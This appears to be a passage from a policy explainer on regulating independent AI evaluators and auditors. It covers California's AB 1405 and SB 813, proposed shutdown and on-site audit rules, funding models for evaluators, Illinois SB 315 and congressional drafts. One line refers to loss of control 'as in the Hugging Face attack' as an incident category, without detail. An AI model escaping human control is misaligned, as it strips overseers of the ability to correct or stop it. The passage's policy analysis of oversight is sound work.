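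From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who carries out a "covered" audit in California to register with the same agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main restrictions. Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter under audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

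These rules address some of Bak-Coleman's points better than AEF-1 does. Depending on how the agency reads them, the ban on employment interests could cover a job discussion, and the ban on financial interests could cover shares in a competitor. The 12-month rule would still let an engineer who had worked on something else at the company join the audit the day after leaving, unless the general ban applied. SB 813 doesn't expressly require its funding reports to list what donors own.

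The definition of a covered audit may matter more than any of this. A covered audit is an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models probably falls outside that definition, and many tests of what a model can do might too. California could therefore have strict rules for compliance audits but none for the work that requires the most expertise.

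The agency will need experts of its own to judge applicants. SB 813 requires it to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors is sensible because they may contradict one another, but they all have an interest in easy criteria, and the law doesn't expressly require group members to declare their shareholdings. Money is another constraint. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals what Congress gave the whole American testing centre for 2026.

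The legislature also removed a strong incentive for lenient audits. An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state attorney general approve private certifiers and write conflict-of-interest rules for them. If a certified model injured someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. That protection would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification and to prefer an undemanding certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

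OpenAI supported both laws, neither of which requires it to undergo an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster and convene experts who would advise him within two months, by mid-November. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists the changes they were to consider:

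- requiring frontier companies to have a designated organisation on site for regular audits
- having such organisations set or approve the standards for verifying companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring an emergency shutdown for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- adding loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack, to the incidents covered by state law.

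The on-site requirement would change the most, because a company could no longer refuse outside evaluators altogether. It might still be able to choose a friendly one, depending on who made the appointment. The same article mentions a proposal for outsiders to write companies' safety plans. An auditor who wrote a plan and later checked it would almost certainly break AB 1405's rule against evaluating one's own work.

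### Four ways to pay an evaluator

SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result is necessary but limited. In the earlier example of a $1 million contract, the fee didn't depend on the findings, but the fear of losing future work still created pressure.

Credit-rating agencies had the same problem. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the seller of a bond usually chooses and pays the agency. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, points out that sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. Congress later considered having a public board assign agencies to some bonds, but sellers still generally choose and pay them.

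Frontier AI companies have fewer evaluators to choose from than sellers of ordinary bonds had rating agencies, at least for the most technical work. State credentials may make it easier to shop for a favourable evaluation, because a company could choose the most lenient of several organisations with the same official status.

| Who pays | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The company, by contract | None; a fixed fee only stops payment for a particular result | The evaluator wants the next contract and continued access |
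| Philanthropists | Dependence on the company's fees | Donors' investments and beliefs; access |
| A common fund that companies pay into | Dependence on one company's fees, if the fund also chooses the evaluator | Companies' influence over the fund; access unless the law guarantees it |
| The state | Dependence on companies and donors for money | Political pressure; access unless the law guarantees it |

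Philanthropy has worked well for METR, but Koivula and Tlaie doubt that it is predictable or large enough to support a whole profession. They propose that each leading company pay a fund 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so one company would contribute between

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

and

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

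At the upper end, one company's contribution would cover the salaries of METR's 35 staff almost three times over, even if each earned $500,000. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. The companies would then have influence while the fund's rules were being written.

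The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Assignment is probably the most valuable part, because it would stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, as it did for factories in Gujarat.

The proposal's weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. If a company could stop contributing after a bad report, the clearinghouse would have to worry about losing that company's fees, much as a single evaluator does now. Another argument in the proposal is that private auditors should do the assessments because recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the government would still oversee the clearinghouse, so a president could try to influence the audits through it.

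Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. This is mildly encouraging, though the company would give up less than it might seem, because it doesn't pay METR and its influence over METR comes from access.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say if they want to be invited back. No method of payment can solve this. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators record what information they need before testing starts, and that an arbitration authority make a binding decision if the company objects. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result, so that a company can't pass by withholding records. Several of them work for evaluation organisations and might benefit from a larger market, but allowing an "insufficient evidence" result would cost almost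 nothing, and AEF-1 could adopt it immediately.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies, but the law names no body to decide who qualifies. If developers pay for their own audits, someone will have to explain how the auditors can still be financially independent of them.

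Compulsory audits can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that belongs to the Forum, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which he wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of New York City. A 2021 law there requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

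A congressional discussion draft of June 2026 would have had the American testing centre license evaluators to audit frontier developers twice a year. It would also have protected evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop a company from suing an evaluator over an honest but damaging report, which the Forum also asked for in its letter. It might also stop people harmed by a model from suing the careless evaluator that wrongly approved it. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, kept the twice-yearly audits and gave the Commerce Department responsibility for licences.

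Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a revised FRONTIER Act set no binding federal safety standards. A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would not need a company to pay or invite them, but they would work for a government that had recently told its own testers to stop publishing.

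Licensing private evaluators would not entirely avoid that problem. The testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and a department that grants licences can usually refuse to renew them. An evaluator whose findings embarrassed the administration might worry about losing its licence as well as its access to the next model. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the grounds for withdrawing a licence, as SB 813 does for suspensions in California, and by letting evaluators appeal to a court.
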